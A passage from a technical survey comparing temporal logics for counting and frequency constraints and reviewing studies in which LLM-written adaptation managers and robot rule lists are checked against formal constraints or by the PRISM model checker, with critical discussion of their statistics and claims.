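Engineers of ordinary software have the same difficulty, since programs start and stop processes all the time. David, Larsen and colleagues give an explicit rule in *Quantified Dynamic Metric Temporal Logic for Dynamic Networks of Stochastic Hybrid Automata*. In their logic, "forall" covers the processes active when it is evaluated, and the writer puts it inside "always" to cover later ones. In one of their examples, a server starts a new process for each client, and the requirement is that at every moment in the first five time units, each waiting client gets to work within ten time units.

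This solution can take a lot of computation, because the checker starts a new copy of the formula for each client at each step. David and colleagues measured formula size and checking time for a similar requirement, over 738 simulated runs in each setting. When the server could handle 15 clients at once, the largest formula in a run averaged 198 symbols and the check took a little over 2 minutes. When it could handle only 10, clients waited longer, the average rose to 2,054 symbols, and the check took almost 18 minutes. Dragon Hunt is far too small for this to matter, but it might matter for a large drone fleet.

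### Whether FCL is finer than LTL

When the numbers in a constraint are fixed, LTL can express it as well as FCL can, but with a longer formula. Töpfer and colleagues write that FCL describes traces at a much finer granularity than LTL, which is true of these constraints only in the sense that FCL's formulas are shorter. For example, LTL can express "in at least 3 of 10 steps" by joining 120 cases with "or", one for each way to choose 3 steps out of 10. One case is that someone farms at the first, second and third steps, and the formula repeats the operator "next" to reach each step.

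A shorter version works like the checker's tally. At any point before the verdict, the village has farmed at 0, 1 or 2 steps and not farmed at anywhere from 0 to 7, which gives 3 × 8 = 24 combinations. Each combination can be a named part of the formula that specifies which part applies next, depending on whether the village farms at the current step. In a full game, the 80% rule means at least 24 of 30 steps, for which the plain list has 593,775 cases and the shorter version has 168 parts.

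Nobody would want to write or check such a formula by hand, and people misread even short formulas in temporal logic. A counting operator therefore makes it easier to decide whether a formula matches a sentence, although it doesn't let the logic express anything new.

FCL can set a requirement on a share of the steps in a run of any length, which LTL can't. For every LTL formula on finite traces, a machine with a fixed amount of memory can check it. Such a machine can't check "at least 80% of the steps". After 100 good steps in a row, a run can have 25 bad ones and still pass, and after 1,000 it can have 250. The machine would have to store the number of bad steps still allowed, which can grow without limit. With fixed memory, it would eventually be in the same state for two runs with different numbers, even though some continuation would make one run pass and the other fail.

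Bednarczyk and Michaliszyn (2020) make the same point in *"Most of" leads to undecidability* with an operator that means "at least half of the earlier steps". With it they can describe correctly balanced brackets, a standard example of something that no machine with fixed memory can recognise. Dragon Hunt does not need this extra power, because no game lasts more than 30 steps and the balance can't grow beyond that.

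The extra power can make satisfiability undecidable, which means that no program can tell, for every formula, whether any trace would satisfy it. Bednarczyk and Michaliszyn prove this for any logic that has "eventually", "and", "not" and their "half of the earlier steps". Model checking is undecidable too. *Erratum to "Frequency Linear-time Temporal Logic"* (2020) proves that satisfiability is also undecidable for a logic with a relaxed "until", in which φ has to hold only at a minimum share of the steps before ψ.

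FCL can express "at least half of the earlier steps" as ◇(0.5·BEG, −BEG) φ, so the full language is also undecidable if nested windows have their natural meaning. The part that Töpfer and colleagues implemented does not allow nested windows, so the proof does not apply to it directly.

This affects other uses of the constraints, such as checking whether two of them contradict each other, but it doesn't affect trace checking, because counting steps in a finished run is easy. Bednarczyk and Michaliszyn also found that satisfiability becomes decidable again if the logic restricts the use of "not" with these operators. A version of FCL for finding contradictions might need a similar restriction.

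### Languages for timed and measured behaviour

Counting operators are older than FCL. *Expressiveness of Metric modalities for continuous time* discusses an operator for "at least n points within the next unit of time". In 2010, Laroussinie, Meyer and Petonnet published *Counting LTL* (cited in *When Do You Start Counting?*, 2024). *Metric Temporal Logic with Counting* (2015) adds minimum and maximum counts to metric temporal logic (MTL), a version of LTL whose operators have time limits.

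Whether counting makes a logic more expressive depends on how the logic treats time. *On the Expressiveness and Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic* (2018) shows that counting adds no expressive power to MTL when the logic describes separate events within a bounded period, which is close to the situation in Dragon Hunt. Counting does add expressive power in continuous time, because there is no list of steps to choose from.

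Signal temporal logic (STL) describes measured quantities such as voltage, speed or distance. Its basic statements compare a value with a threshold, and its temporal operators apply over time intervals. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that a check can return a number, called the robustness, as well as a yes or no. A positive robustness means that the formula is true. For "x is at least c", the robustness is x − c. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, "always" takes the smallest value over the interval, and "eventually" takes the largest.

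In Dragon Hunt, robustness would show how close the dragon came to dying. If the dragon survives with 3 health points, "the dragon's health eventually reaches zero" has a robustness of −3, and if nobody hurts the dragon, it is −50. FCL reports a violation with a count of zero in both cases. But robustness can miss differences that a count captures. For "always", it depends only on the worst moment, so as Chen and colleagues point out, a single brief glitch and a long series of equally bad violations get the same score.

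Their own language, CT-STL, therefore adds an operator for "φ holds for at least a total time τ within the interval I". It is nearly the same as FCL's "within", but the interval can also start later than the current step. One of their examples comes from a standard for connecting equipment such as solar panels to the power grid. In any minute, the voltage may exceed 1.7 times its normal peak for at most 1.6 milliseconds in total. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, a minute has 600,000 steps, and the voltage must stay at or below the limit in at least 599,984 of them.

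STL can express such requirements, because CT-STL works in discrete steps and STL can list the possibilities just as LTL can. Chen and colleagues' claim that neither STL nor any other temporal logic that they know of can do so is therefore too strong. But the plain list for the power grid would have about 10⁷⁹ cases, so their claim is reasonable in practice.

| Language | At least 3 of 10 steps | At least 80% of a run of any length | Result of a check |
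|---|---|---|---|
| LTL | long formula | impossible | yes or no |
| STL | long formula | impossible | yes or no, with a margin |
| CT-STL | one operator | impossible | yes or no, with a margin |
| FCL | one operator | one operator | yes or no, with a count |

### Languages for collective and adaptive systems

The logic with horizons that Töpfer and colleagues refer to is GLoTL. *A Logical Framework for Reasoning About Local and Global Properties* (Loreti, 2022) introduced it for collective systems. GLoTL distinguishes local properties, which concern one member's behaviour, from global properties, which concern the whole system. In Dragon Hunt, "this warrior reaches the cave" would be local and "at least half of the warriors are in the cave" would be global. FCL handles local properties with quantifiers and global properties with the sizes of sets.

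A horizon is roughly how far ahead a checker has to look. *Distributed Policy Synthesis of Multi-Agent Systems With Graph Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) defines it for a related logic as the shortest trace sufficient to decide whether a formula holds. If something has to happen within 3 steps, counted from every step between 0 and 10, the horizon is 13. Horizons add up like this when one window contains another, so Töpfer and colleagues see them as the way to define nested windows. Horizons also indicate how long a test run has to be.

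FCL has the count n and the values MAX and BEG, which GLoTL lacks, but GLoTL has better tools. Loreti provides a model-checking algorithm whose running time grows in proportion to the sizes of the formula and the model, and a statistical algorithm for systems with many members. *Monitoring Local and Global Properties of Collective Adaptive Systems* (Del Giudice, Loreti and colleagues, 2024) adds an algorithm for checking runs as they happen. GLoTL would be the better choice for someone who wants to examine every behaviour of a drone fleet and doesn't need counts.

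Most people who know what a controller should do would rather not write in any of these languages. *Runtime Verification of Self-Adaptive Systems with Changing Requirements* (Carwehl, Vogel and colleagues, 2023) lets them fill in sentence patterns, which a program translates into MTL. One pattern is "If P has occurred, then in response S eventually holds between t₁ and t₂". The main example is a network of medical sensors on a patient's body. When the central unit requests data, the thermometer has to reply within 2 seconds, and the pulse sensor within 2 seconds after that.

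Their system also allows requirements to change during the run. If a doctor adds a sensor, the checker keeps its record of which sensors have already replied. Updating the checker this way was over five times faster than installing a new one and restarting. FCL's obligations could work similarly. If someone raised "3 of 10 steps" to "4 of 10" at step 6, the tally so far would still be valid, but the checker would have to reopen the obligation if it had already closed it as satisfied.

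Two older languages handle requirements that change. A-LTL, which Ji Zhang and Betty Cheng published in 2006, adds an operator to LTL for switching from one requirement to another. The system satisfies the first requirement up to some point and the second from then on. A further condition must hold at the switch. For Dragon Hunt, the first requirement could be "someone farms at every step", the second "someone attacks at every step", and the condition could be that the village has three warriors when it switches. FCL has no operator for this. Töpfer and colleagues instead use fixed numbers, such as requiring an attack by step 15, which may suit one starting state better than another.

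RELAX, which Jon Whittle and colleagues introduced in 2009, is a structured form of English with phrases such as "as early as possible" and "as many as possible". Its statements are defined in fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. FLAGS, which Yang and colleagues include in their survey, also allows requirements to be partly satisfied, so that a system can keep running at lower performance in unexpected conditions.

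Fuzzy logic suits a word like "mostly" because it scores the degree to which a requirement is met. In FCL, a village whose warriors are in the cave for 79% of the game fails and one with 80% passes, although no player would notice the difference. In a fuzzy logic, both would score almost the same. But the person who wrote "mostly" would have to choose more numbers than with FCL, including what score 79% should get and what score is high enough to accept the controller.

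## Simulation experiments that repair controllers from constraint violations

A program that can evaluate the constraints can also run an LLM-written controller, find the constraints it breaks, and ask the LLM for a better version, without anyone having to read the code. In February 2026, Töpfer and colleagues tried this on Dragon Hunt and on a simulated farm. In April, Töpfer and colleagues followed with a shorter study of Dragon Hunt alone.

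They had reason to think an LLM would need the help. Töpfer, Bureš and colleagues (2026), in *On limits of LLMs in adaptation of ensemble-based architectures*, had already used Dragon Hunt, mainly to test an LLM that assigned the villagers itself at every step. They also had an LLM write the code of an adaptation manager without any feedback, and the results were underwhelming. The newer studies therefore borrow from vibe coding, in which a person tells an LLM what its code does wrong but doesn't edit the code. In these studies, a program gives that feedback instead of a person.

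### One cycle of the loop

A person whom Töpfer and colleagues call the architect first describes the rules of the game in ordinary language, then fills in a structured specification that lists the kinds of components, their attributes and the groups available in each place. The specification also includes the strategy in plain English: all warriors should go to the cave and attack, while all farmers should stay in the village and farm or spawn new villagers.

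The architect also writes the English sentence and the FCL formula for each functional constraint, and the system does not compare them. The wish to keep farmers at home appears in the sentence, the formula and the strategy, and the architect has to keep all three in agreement.

A program builds the prompt from this material. The prompt includes a Python class with two empty methods, `assign_in_village` and `assign_in_cave`, for the LLM to fill in. It lists the names of the attributes that the code can read, such as a villager's role and health, but not their values, because the game hasn't started yet. It uses the word "groups" for ensembles, which the researchers thought was less ambiguous for an LLM. It includes a warning that the code must assign every villager to exactly one group at every step, including villagers who continue the same task. The LLM has to reason about the problem,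 then describe its manager, and then write the code.

Next, a program loads the code and plays one whole game with it from each starting state. The state with a warrior uses random seed 42, and the state without warriors uses seed 123. During each game, the checker examines every assignment the manager proposes.

Some of the checks are the same for any system. Töpfer and colleagues call them generic constraints:

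- The LLM's answer contains Python code that runs and fits the class in the prompt.
- The code raises no errors during the game.
- The manager uses only groups that exist in that place, so it can't have someone farm in the cave.
- Every component is in exactly one group.

The functional constraints are specific to the system. Dragon Hunt has the five from the previous section and two more, which require the village to spawn farmers at least three times and every warrior to go to the cave at least once.

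If a manager fails any check, the LLM gets a violation report, a short list of the broken constraints, such as "Warrior John should attack the Dragon after moving to the Cave." An entry can also give the steps and villagers concerned. The LLM then rewrites the manager, with the original prompt and its earlier answers still in the conversation. The cycle ends when a manager passes every check in every game, or after ten failed attempts.

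Töpfer and colleagues repeatedly saw the same kinds of failure in preliminary runs. Some managers crashed or returned the wrong type of data. Others left a villager out, put one in two groups or invented a group name. The generic constraints catch all of these failures. The remaining managers ran without errors but played badly, for example by attacking too late or wasting wheat, and only the functional constraints catch that.

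Repairs are typically small. Suppose a manager farms enough but keeps its warriors at home too long. The report shows that nobody attacked in steps 1 to 15, so the LLM adds a rule that sends two warriors to the cave once the village has a certain amount of wheat. In the researchers' experience, a report about a particular villager leads to a focused fix like this more often than to a new strategy.

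### Six combinations of prompt and feedback

The researchers wanted to know how detailed the feedback has to be, so they compared three kinds:

- Metrics only: how the games went, such as the share of games won and the number of steps to a win.
- Generic violations only: crashes and grouping errors, with no explanation of bad play.
- Full feedback: violations of both the generic and the functional constraints.

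They combined each kind with two versions of the first prompt. Both versions included the strategy, but only one listed the functional constraints in plain language. They ran each of the six combinations ten times, because an LLM's answers to the same prompt vary, and counted the attempts until a manager passed. A manager passed only if it satisfied every generic and functional constraint, even in the combinations where the LLM never received the functional ones.

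The main results for Dragon Hunt come from GPT-5 nano, a small model that OpenAI released in August 2025. The researchers chose a weak model because it would probably need more than one attempt. Current models would probably need fewer attempts.

### Results on Dragon Hunt

In most runs, the LLM produced a valid manager within a few attempts. Töpfer and colleagues found little difference between the three kinds of feedback when the first prompt listed the functional constraints, but full feedback worked best when the prompt left them out. With metrics or generic violations alone, at least a few runs had no valid manager after ten attempts.

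In April, Töpfer and colleagues concluded that the reliability of this way of programming depends mainly on how precise the feedback is. The Dragon Hunt results support a narrower conclusion. The table shows when the LLM sees the functional constraints in each combination.

| Feedback | Constraints in the first prompt | Constraints left out of the first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Metrics only | from the start | never |
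| Generic violations only | from the start | never |
| Full feedback | from the start | after breaking them |

The combinations in which the LLM never saw the constraints did worst. The LLM could infer some constraints from the strategy, such as keeping the farmers at home. But nothing in the rules or the strategy suggests that the village has to spawn farmers at three separate steps, or that the threshold for "mostly" is 80% of the steps. The LLM could therefore write a manager that wins every game, receive a report of a 100% win rate, and still fail. The result is unsurprising, and Töpfer and colleagues expected it, because the constraints also decided which managers were valid.

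With full feedback, the LLM learns both that a requirement exists and where the manager broke it. The combinations with the constraints in the first prompt come closer to separating the two, because the LLM has the requirements from the start and the functional part of the report adds only which ones failed and how. On Dragon Hunt, that addition made little difference, possibly because GPT-5 nano did so well with the list of constraints that no feedback could improve much on it. A further combination, in which the report named the broken requirement but left out the steps and villagers, would show how much those details help.

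The samples are also small. Each bar chart in the studies shows the number of attempts for ten runs, and the researchers compare the charts by eye. If all ten runs with full feedback succeeded and three of the ten with metrics failed, the difference could easily be due to chance. Even if the two kinds of feedback were equally good, all three failures would fall in one group about one time in five. With five failures, this would happen about 3% of the time. A difference of "a few" failed runs may therefore be real, but ten repetitions are too few to establish it. The April study doesn't help much, because it uses the same game, the same LLM and the same six combinations.

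### Smart Farm

The other example, Smart Farm, comes from AFarCloud, a European research project the group took part in. Smart Farm simulates the drone fleet that protects crops from birds. The birds fly from field to field, so the adaptation manager has to keep moving drones to the most threatened fields. The aim is to minimise damage, measured as a percentage of the field area.

The drone problem is harder than Dragon Hunt. The game treats villagers with the same role as interchangeable, so a manager can mostly work with numbers, such as how many warriors to send. Drones are in different places, so it matters which one goes where. Each field also has its own protecting group, whereas Dragon Hunt has only one group for each task. As with the game, the researchers refined their six functional constraints after some initial experiments.

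GPT-5 nano often failed to produce a valid manager on Smart Farm, so the researchers also used GPT-5 mini, a somewhat more capable model from the same month. The results were similar to those on Dragon Hunt. Full feedback usually led to a valid manager within a few attempts, and other kinds of feedback did worse. GPT-5 nano frequently failed when neither the prompt nor the feedback contained the functional constraints. Smart Farm is probably the better test of feedback because a harder task leaves more room for improvement.

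The generated managers that passed had a median damage rate of 6.9%, compared with 7.0% for a manager the researchers had earlier written by hand. The researchers describe the generated managers as performing "almost as well", but the generated managers' median was slightly lower, so the two are about level. For someone who wants to protect a field, this is the most useful result in either study because it measures damage and not only whether the manager followed instructions.

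The median covers only the managers that passed, and half of those had damage of 6.9% or more, perhaps much more. The hand-written manager came from the same group and may not be close to the best possible. The comparison would also be more informative if it included the damage when the drones stay where they are and the damage under the managers that the checker rejected. If the rejected managers also lost about 7% of the crop, the constraints would not be separating good managers from bad ones.

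The birds are simulated too, and real ones may behave differently. Töpfer and colleagues did not test the method on any real system. They expect that writing constraints for a real system could be demanding, because the architect would have to describe it in enough detail and keep the constraints in line with the system's goals.

### Managers that met every constraint and lost

Before the main experiment on Dragon Hunt, the researchers tuned the constraints until every lost game had a violation that explained the loss. While tuning, they found the managers mentioned earlier, which spawned their warriors too slowly and lost. The constraints set no deadline for spawning, so a manager could leave most of it until late in the game.

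The 15-step deadline for an attack and the starting state without warriors solved the problem together, although neither directly restricts the pace of spawning and neither would have done much alone. If the village starts with a warrior, that warrior can travel at step 1 and attack at step 2, which meets the deadline without any spawning. If the village starts with two farmers but has no deadline, the manager can still spawn warriors slowly. With both changes, the first attack has to come from a new warrior, because the farmers may not leave the village, and the village has to spawn that warrior by step 13 to leave one step for travelling and one for attacking.

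This deadline is still easy to meet. Two farmers produce 20 wheat in two steps and can spawn a warrior at step 3, and the warrior can attack at step 5. But the deadline was enough for the LLM, and in the main experiment every manager that passed the checks also won.

The value of this result depends on whether the checker used the formula "the game is won" in the main experiment. Töpfer and colleagues list this formula for Dragon Hunt, and it requires the dragon's health to reach zero. If the checker used it, every valid manager won its test games by definition. The researchers write that they "managed to design the constraints" so that all valid managers won, which suggests that they left the formula out. In that case the result is real evidence, because the LLM wrote these managers after the researchers had settled on the constraints.

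Even so, the other seven constraints don't guarantee a win. A manager could send each warrior to the cave, have it attack once, and leave it idle there for the rest of the game, while the farmers stay home, farm, and spawn three warriors and three farmers. The village starts with one warrior, so it makes four attacks and does 12 points of damage. The dragon survives with 38 points, and the manager has usually broken no constraint.

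An LLM is unlikely to write such a manager, because it is prompted to kill the dragon as fast as possible. The constraints seem to work well for checking code that was already written to achieve the right goal, but they would work badly as a definition of that goal.

Adding winning to the conditions for accepting a manager would be simple, and there is little reason not to do it. The other constraints would still be needed, because a report that the manager lost gives the LLM very little information about what to fix. For drones or factory equipment, there may be no single event that marks success as the dragon's death does, and then someone has to find another measure that doesn't come from the constraints.

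The constraints also describe one way of playing, so a manager that sends the farmers to help finish off the dragon fails, even if it wins sooner. That is fair if the architect really wants the farmers at home, and the strategy does ask for it. But the April study also recommends scaffolding, Töpfer and colleagues' term for starting with simple constraints that push the LLM towards a workable strategy and relaxing or refining them later. Their example requires someone to farm in at least 3 of the first 10 steps. Farming matters in this game only as a way to win, so this constraint is a hint about strategy. If the architect forgets to remove it, the checker will reject good managers that don't follow it.

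### Whether people can stop reading the code

The April study is about people who can't program, such as game designers, city planners and building engineers. Töpfer and colleagues conclude that precise feedback removes the need for a person to inspect the code. They did not inspect it in detail in their experiments, and the managers that passed played well. The claim therefore holds for these two simulations.

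But the researchers also did work that a building engineer would find about as hard as reading Python. They wrote the constraints in FCL, a logic they had designed. They noticed that some managers passed the constraints but still lost, studied how those managers had played, worked out which constraint was too weak, and fixed the problem by changing the constraints and starting states. In February, they wrote that people might have to take part in the loop for this reason. No game designer, planner or engineer took part in either study, so it is unknown whether they could do this work.

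The method does reduce the work, because a person can write seven constraints once and use them to check any number of managers from any LLM, instead of reading the code afresh for each new version.

### Loops that stalled

The LLM sometimes stopped making progress, and it did so often when the feedback contained only metrics. After a lost game, the LLM received the message "win rate is 0%", wrote another manager, and received the same message again. After several rounds, the new managers differed slightly in code but played the same way. Töpfer and colleagues show two runs side by side, one that reached a valid manager after three attempts and one that never improved.

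If the village never wins, the win rate is 0% whether the dragon is left with 1 health point or all 50, so the LLM can't tell from the win rate that it has made an improvement until the village wins. According to the April study, the metrics also include the dragon's remaining health, the number of steps survived and the wheat left at the end, which should make improvements visible. Even so, Töpfer and colleagues found that metrics alone often led to a stall. They also describe the LLM swinging between extremes. One manager spawns so many villagers that the wheat runs out, and another sends everyone to attack, leaving nobody to farm.

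The researchers suggest abandoning a stalled conversation and starting over, because the record of failed attempts seems to confuse the LLM. They didn't test having the LLM start afresh on every try, so their experiments can't separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of having up to ten tries.

The loop can also stall for reasons unrelated to the LLM. If two constraints contradict each other, or one requires something the game's rules make impossible, every manager will fail and the loop will run to its limit. This looks the same as a stall caused by a weak model or vague feedback, and a person who can't read the formulas would have a hard time telling the causes apart. A constraint that appears in all ten reports is a good place to start looking.

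### Fixed seeds and random runs

Fixed seeds are convenient for repairing code because, if a manager fails with seed 42, the researchers can run the next version with the same seed. Fixed seeds are much less useful for judging the finished manager, because rerunning the same code with the same seed produces the same game.

A manager can also pass by luck, and the loop makes this more likely because it stops and reports success as soon as one manager passes. Suppose a manager breaks some constraint in 30% of all possible games. It will pass two randomly chosen games 49% of the time, since 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If the LLM writes ten managers of this quality, each playing a little differently so that the dragon's attacks also vary, the chance that at least one passes both games is 1 − 0.51¹⁰, or about 99.9%.

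Töpfer and colleagues address part of this worry by requiring a manager to pass from several starting states and with several seeds. They also observed that managers that passed tended to play sensibly from different starting states, farming early and then travelling and attacking. For future work, they propose generating random scenarios to find rare but harmful failures.

Random runs would allow a statement about games that nobody has played. Let p be the probability that a manager breaks a constraint in a random game. It then passes n independent games with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If it passes all of them, one can rule out, with 95% confidence, every value of p for which this probability is below 5%. The largest value that remains is

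p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This gives, with 95% confidence, a failure rate of at most 9.5% for a manager that passes all of 30 independent random games. The table gives the bound for other numbers of games.

| Independent games, all passed | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

For more than about 20 games, 3 divided by the number of games is a good approximation. The LLM does not take part in the games, so even 300 of them should take very little compute in a simulation as simple as Dragon Hunt.

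The bound holds only if the manager is tested on new games. If the loop used 30 random games to decide when to stop, the confidence would be lower than 95%. For example, a manager with a failure rate of 10% passes all 30 games about 4% of the time, but if the LLM produces ten such managers, the chance that at least one passes is about 35%. The architect should therefore test the final manager once, after the loop finishes, on seeds that the loop never used.

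The starting states matter in the same way. Thirty games that all begin with two farmers and a warrior support a bound only for that state. To cover more states, the architect has to describe a range of them and pick from it at random. The bound then applies to an average over that range, so a manager could still fail every time from one rare state.

In Dragon Hunt, requiring a perfect record may be unreasonable, because even a very good manager can't always stop the dragon from eating a warrior before the required attack. With one failure in 30 games, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 15%. A fairer test might be to run a hand-written manager on the same random games and compare the two failure rates.

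Mistakes in the constraints can't be found by running more games. The manager whose warriors each attack once and then stand idle would satisfy the constraints in nearly all of its 300 games, even though it would lose all of them.

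## Model-checking experiments with generated rule lists

Playing 300 random games can show, with 95% confidence, that a Dragon Hunt manager fails at most 1% of the time. A model checker can compute the failure rate without playing any games, if it is given a model of everything that can happen. Arya and colleagues applied model checking to controllers that an LLM writes once and a robot reuses on many maps.

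The main example is a Markov decision process in which a robot starts in the top-left cell of a square grid and has to visit three goals in order. A move succeeds with probability 0.7, and the robot slips to each side with probability 0.15. An obstacle moves through a fixed cycle of cells, one per step. Each state consists of the robot's cell, the goals it has reached and the obstacle's position.

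The requirements put bounds on probabilities:

- `P≥0.8 [F at₂]`: the robot reaches the second goal with a probability of at least 0.8.
- `P≥0.8 [¬at₂ U at₁]`: with a probability of at least 0.8, it reaches the first goal without entering the second one before that.
- `P≥0.7 [G (seg₁ ⇒ ¬collision)]`: it avoids the moving obstacle on the way to the first goal with a probability of at least 0.7.

The other goals have matching formulas.

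### What a rule list allows

Each rule in a list pairs a condition with an action, which is either a particular move or "any". The conditions use features of each move that the researchers defined by hand. For example, `closer` means that the move brings the robot closer to the next goal, `early` that it enters a goal out of turn, and `risky` that it could slip onto the patrol path or into a later goal. One of the rules that the LLM Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote is

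`!wall & closer & !risky & !obstacle & !early → any`

where "!" means "not". It allows every move that brings the robot closer to the next goal without hitting a wall, meeting the obstacle, entering a goal too soon or risking a bad slip.

In each state, the first rule that allows at least one move determines which moves are available. If it allows two moves, both are available, and if no rule allows any move, all moves are available. Because the features refer to "the next goal" and not to a particular cell, the same list works on a map of any size. The prompt also forbids every number except 0 and 1 in the conditions, so the LLM can't write the coordinates of one map into its rules.

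### The worst case

The model checker PRISM computes the probability of meeting each requirement under the least favourable choices that the list allows. Suppose the requirement is to reach a goal, and let x(s) be the lowest probability of doing so from state s. Then x(s) is 1 at the goal and 0 wherever the allowed moves could avoid the goal forever. In every other state,

x(s) = min over allowed moves a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′),

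where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that move a leads from s to s′, and the sum covers all next states s′. If a list leaves two moves open, one with a 0.85 chance of success and the other with 0.79, the result is 0.79. A list that allowed every move in every cell would score 0 on an open grid, because the robot could keep stepping away from the goal.

If the worst case meets the bound, even a controller that chooses at random among the allowed moves meets it. In practice, the robot runs a "frozen" version of the list, which takes the first allowed move in a fixed order of preference.

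### A list rejected at 0.793

The adaptation manager keeps a library of rule lists. Before the robot starts on a new map, the manager builds a model of that map, and PRISM checks the current list against every requirement. If the list fails, PRISM checks the others in the library. If they all fail, the manager prompts the LLM for a new one.

In the researchers' example, the current list reaches the second goal before the third with a worst-case probability of 0.793, just below the required 0.8, and no other stored list passes. The manager requests a new list that works on the new map and on three small maps from the current list's training. The new list's worst-case probability is 0.822, so the manager deploys it and adds it to the library.

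Test runs could hardly have made this distinction, because telling a success rate of 0.793 from one of 0.8 with 95% confidence takes over 12,000 runs. As with "mostly" in Dragon Hunt, it is unclear whether anyone would care about the difference, since the researchers took the thresholds from earlier work and not from people who use robots.

### Feedback and repair by small edits

When a new list fails, the LLM receives the worst-case probabilities and up to three requirements that the list missed by the widest margins. For each requirement, the feedback describes the two states from which a run is most likely to move directly into a state where failure is certain, such as a collision. For each of the two states, it gives the rule that applied, the moves that rule allowed, and the risk of every possible move.

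One early rule list avoided the obstacle on the way to the first goal with a probability of 0.187, below the required 0.7. About 19% of runs failed from a single state, in which the obstacle was about to enter the cell to the robot's right.

| Move | Closer to the goal | Risk of a collision at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Up (into the wall) | no | 0.15 |
| Right | yes | 0.70 |
| Down | yes | 0.15 |
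| Left | no | none |

The third rule had allowed only "down". In its next answer, the LLM added `!risky` to that rule, which excludes such moves wherever the rule applies, on any map. The feedback never includes the best move, because the researchers wanted the LLM to improve its rules rather than copy individual decisions.

The violation reports in Dragon Hunt also included the broken constraint and the steps involved, but they were based on one or two games. In these experiments, the model checker finds the dangerous states across all possible runs, and the feedback identifies the faulty rule as well.

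The system runs six or eight of these conversations separately, each with up to seven answers, and ranks all the lists by their smallest margin over the thresholds. With a threshold of 0.8, a list at 0.793 has a margin of −0.007. A program then repairs the best lists without the LLM by trying small edits, such as dropping a rule, adding a condition or swapping two neighbouring rules. It keeps the first edit that raises the sum of the margins over all training maps and requirements, then starts again from the edited list.

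### Results on unseen maps

Arya and colleagues had the LLMs write rule lists for small maps and then checked the lists on maps the LLMs had not been given. Of these test maps, 42 had obstacles in random places and measured up to 20 × 20 cells, compared with at most 11 × 11 in training. The other 72 followed three patterns, such as rooms joined by doors, with 24 maps for each pattern. They measured 15 × 15 to 20 × 20, compared with at most 8 × 8 in training. The table shows the average share of test maps on which a controller met every requirement.

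| Controller | Random maps | Patterned maps |
|---|---|---|
| Rule lists by Claude Haiku 5.5 | 91.3% | 89.4% |
| Rule lists by GPT-6 Luna | 84.9% | 68.1% |
| Rule lists by Gemini 3.8 Flash | 85.1% | 94.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 77.0% | 60.2% |
| Decision trees using the hand-written features | 57.7% | 59.7% |
| Decision trees using raw positions | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| *Claude Haiku 5.5, restarts in place of feedback* | 77.0% | 75.0% |
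| *Claude Haiku 5.5, no repair* | 85.7% | 71.8% |
| *Claude Haiku 5.5, first answer only* | 76.2% | 43.1% |

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, used the same features as the LLM but did worse than the LLM's revised rule lists. The LLM's first lists were no better than reinforcement learning on the random maps and were worse on the patterned ones, so its lead comes from checking and revising the lists. The learned policies were not revised this way, and giving reinforcement learning the same repair step would have made the comparison fairer.

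The hand-written features also matter a great deal. Decision trees went from 1.2% to 57.7% on the random maps when they could use these features, more than half the way to the LLM's 91.3%.

The method failed on long games of Pac-Man. The requirement was that two randomly moving ghosts catch Pac-Man with a probability of at most 0.56. The LLMs wrote rules for games of 14 to 18 steps, and no controller of any kind met the requirement in games longer than 20 steps, including the two test lengths of 50 and 100. At 50 steps, even a perfect player gets caught with a probability only 0.009 below the threshold, so a rule list has to be almost optimal to pass. At 100 steps, PRISM couldn't build the full model, so nobody knows whether any controller could pass.

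On a third problem, about software that allocates a Mars rover's resources, the LLMs' rule lists passed every test. The decision trees that used raw data did too, because the best actions hardly change from one instance to the next.

### Feedback compared with restarts

The Dragon Hunt experiments couldn't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of having several tries. To do this, Arya and colleagues tested a version of their system in which the LLM started afresh from the original prompt each time, under the same limits on the number of attempts. On random maps, the versions with and without feedback both used about 56 LLM calls for each training set. The lists written with feedback passed on 91.3% of the test maps. Those from restarts passed on 77.0%, so without feedback the extra attempts added little to the 76.2% for a single answer.

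The evidence from the patterned maps is weaker. The version with feedback led by a similar amount, 89.4% to 75.0%, but results varied so much between runs that the difference isn't statistically significant. Both versions passed on all of their small training maps, and the gap appeared only on the larger maps.

Earlier studies of tasks without randomness found that asking an LLM again worked about as well as telling it about its errors. The result here may differ because the feedback contains probabilities, which show the LLM how close it is to meeting the requirement and where most of the risk lies. The experiment doesn't show which part of the feedback helps, because no version gave the LLM the probabilities without the dangerous states and the rules responsible.

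### Checking a stored list, writing a new one, or synthesis

PRISM took a median of 2.7 seconds to check a stored list on a new map, while generating a list took a median of 808 seconds, about 300 times as long. PRISM can instead compute a strategy for each map separately. On the grid worlds, this synthesis took 15 to 103 times as long as checking a stored list but was still faster than generating a new list at every size the researchers timed. Generating a list therefore saves time only if the robot reuses it.

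Let G be the time to generate a list, V the time to verify it on one map and S the time to synthesise a strategy for one map. Over n maps, the list costs less if G + nV < nS, or

n > G / (S − V).

For example, if synthesis takes 100 seconds longer than verification on each map, a list that took 808 seconds to generate saves time overall from the ninth map on. In the experiments, this took about nine patterned maps of 10 × 10 cells, but only three of 14 × 14, because synthesis slows down quickly as maps grow.

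The comparison on the grid worlds is limited by what PRISM can export. It can determine whether one strategy meets all the requirements together, but it can't export that strategy, so the robot couldn't have used the result.

How much time the library saves depends on how often a stored list fits the next map. The researchers tried three sequences of 12 maps with three different starting libraries. A stored list fit 30 or 31 of the 36 maps, and generating new lists raised this to 34 or 35. In the remaining cases, the manager postponed the robot's run even though a suitable strategy existed. These results may be slightly optimistic because the researchers used the same maps while developing their prompts.

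### What the guarantee depends on

PRISM's result holds for the model, not for the building the robot drives in. Small errors in a model can matter a lot. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a children's board game in which the players roll a die and try to collect all the fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. With a fair die, the best strategy wins with a probability of 0.63. If the probability of each face can be anywhere from 5/36 to 7/36 instead of exactly 1/6, the best chance of winning can range from 0.43 to 0.80.

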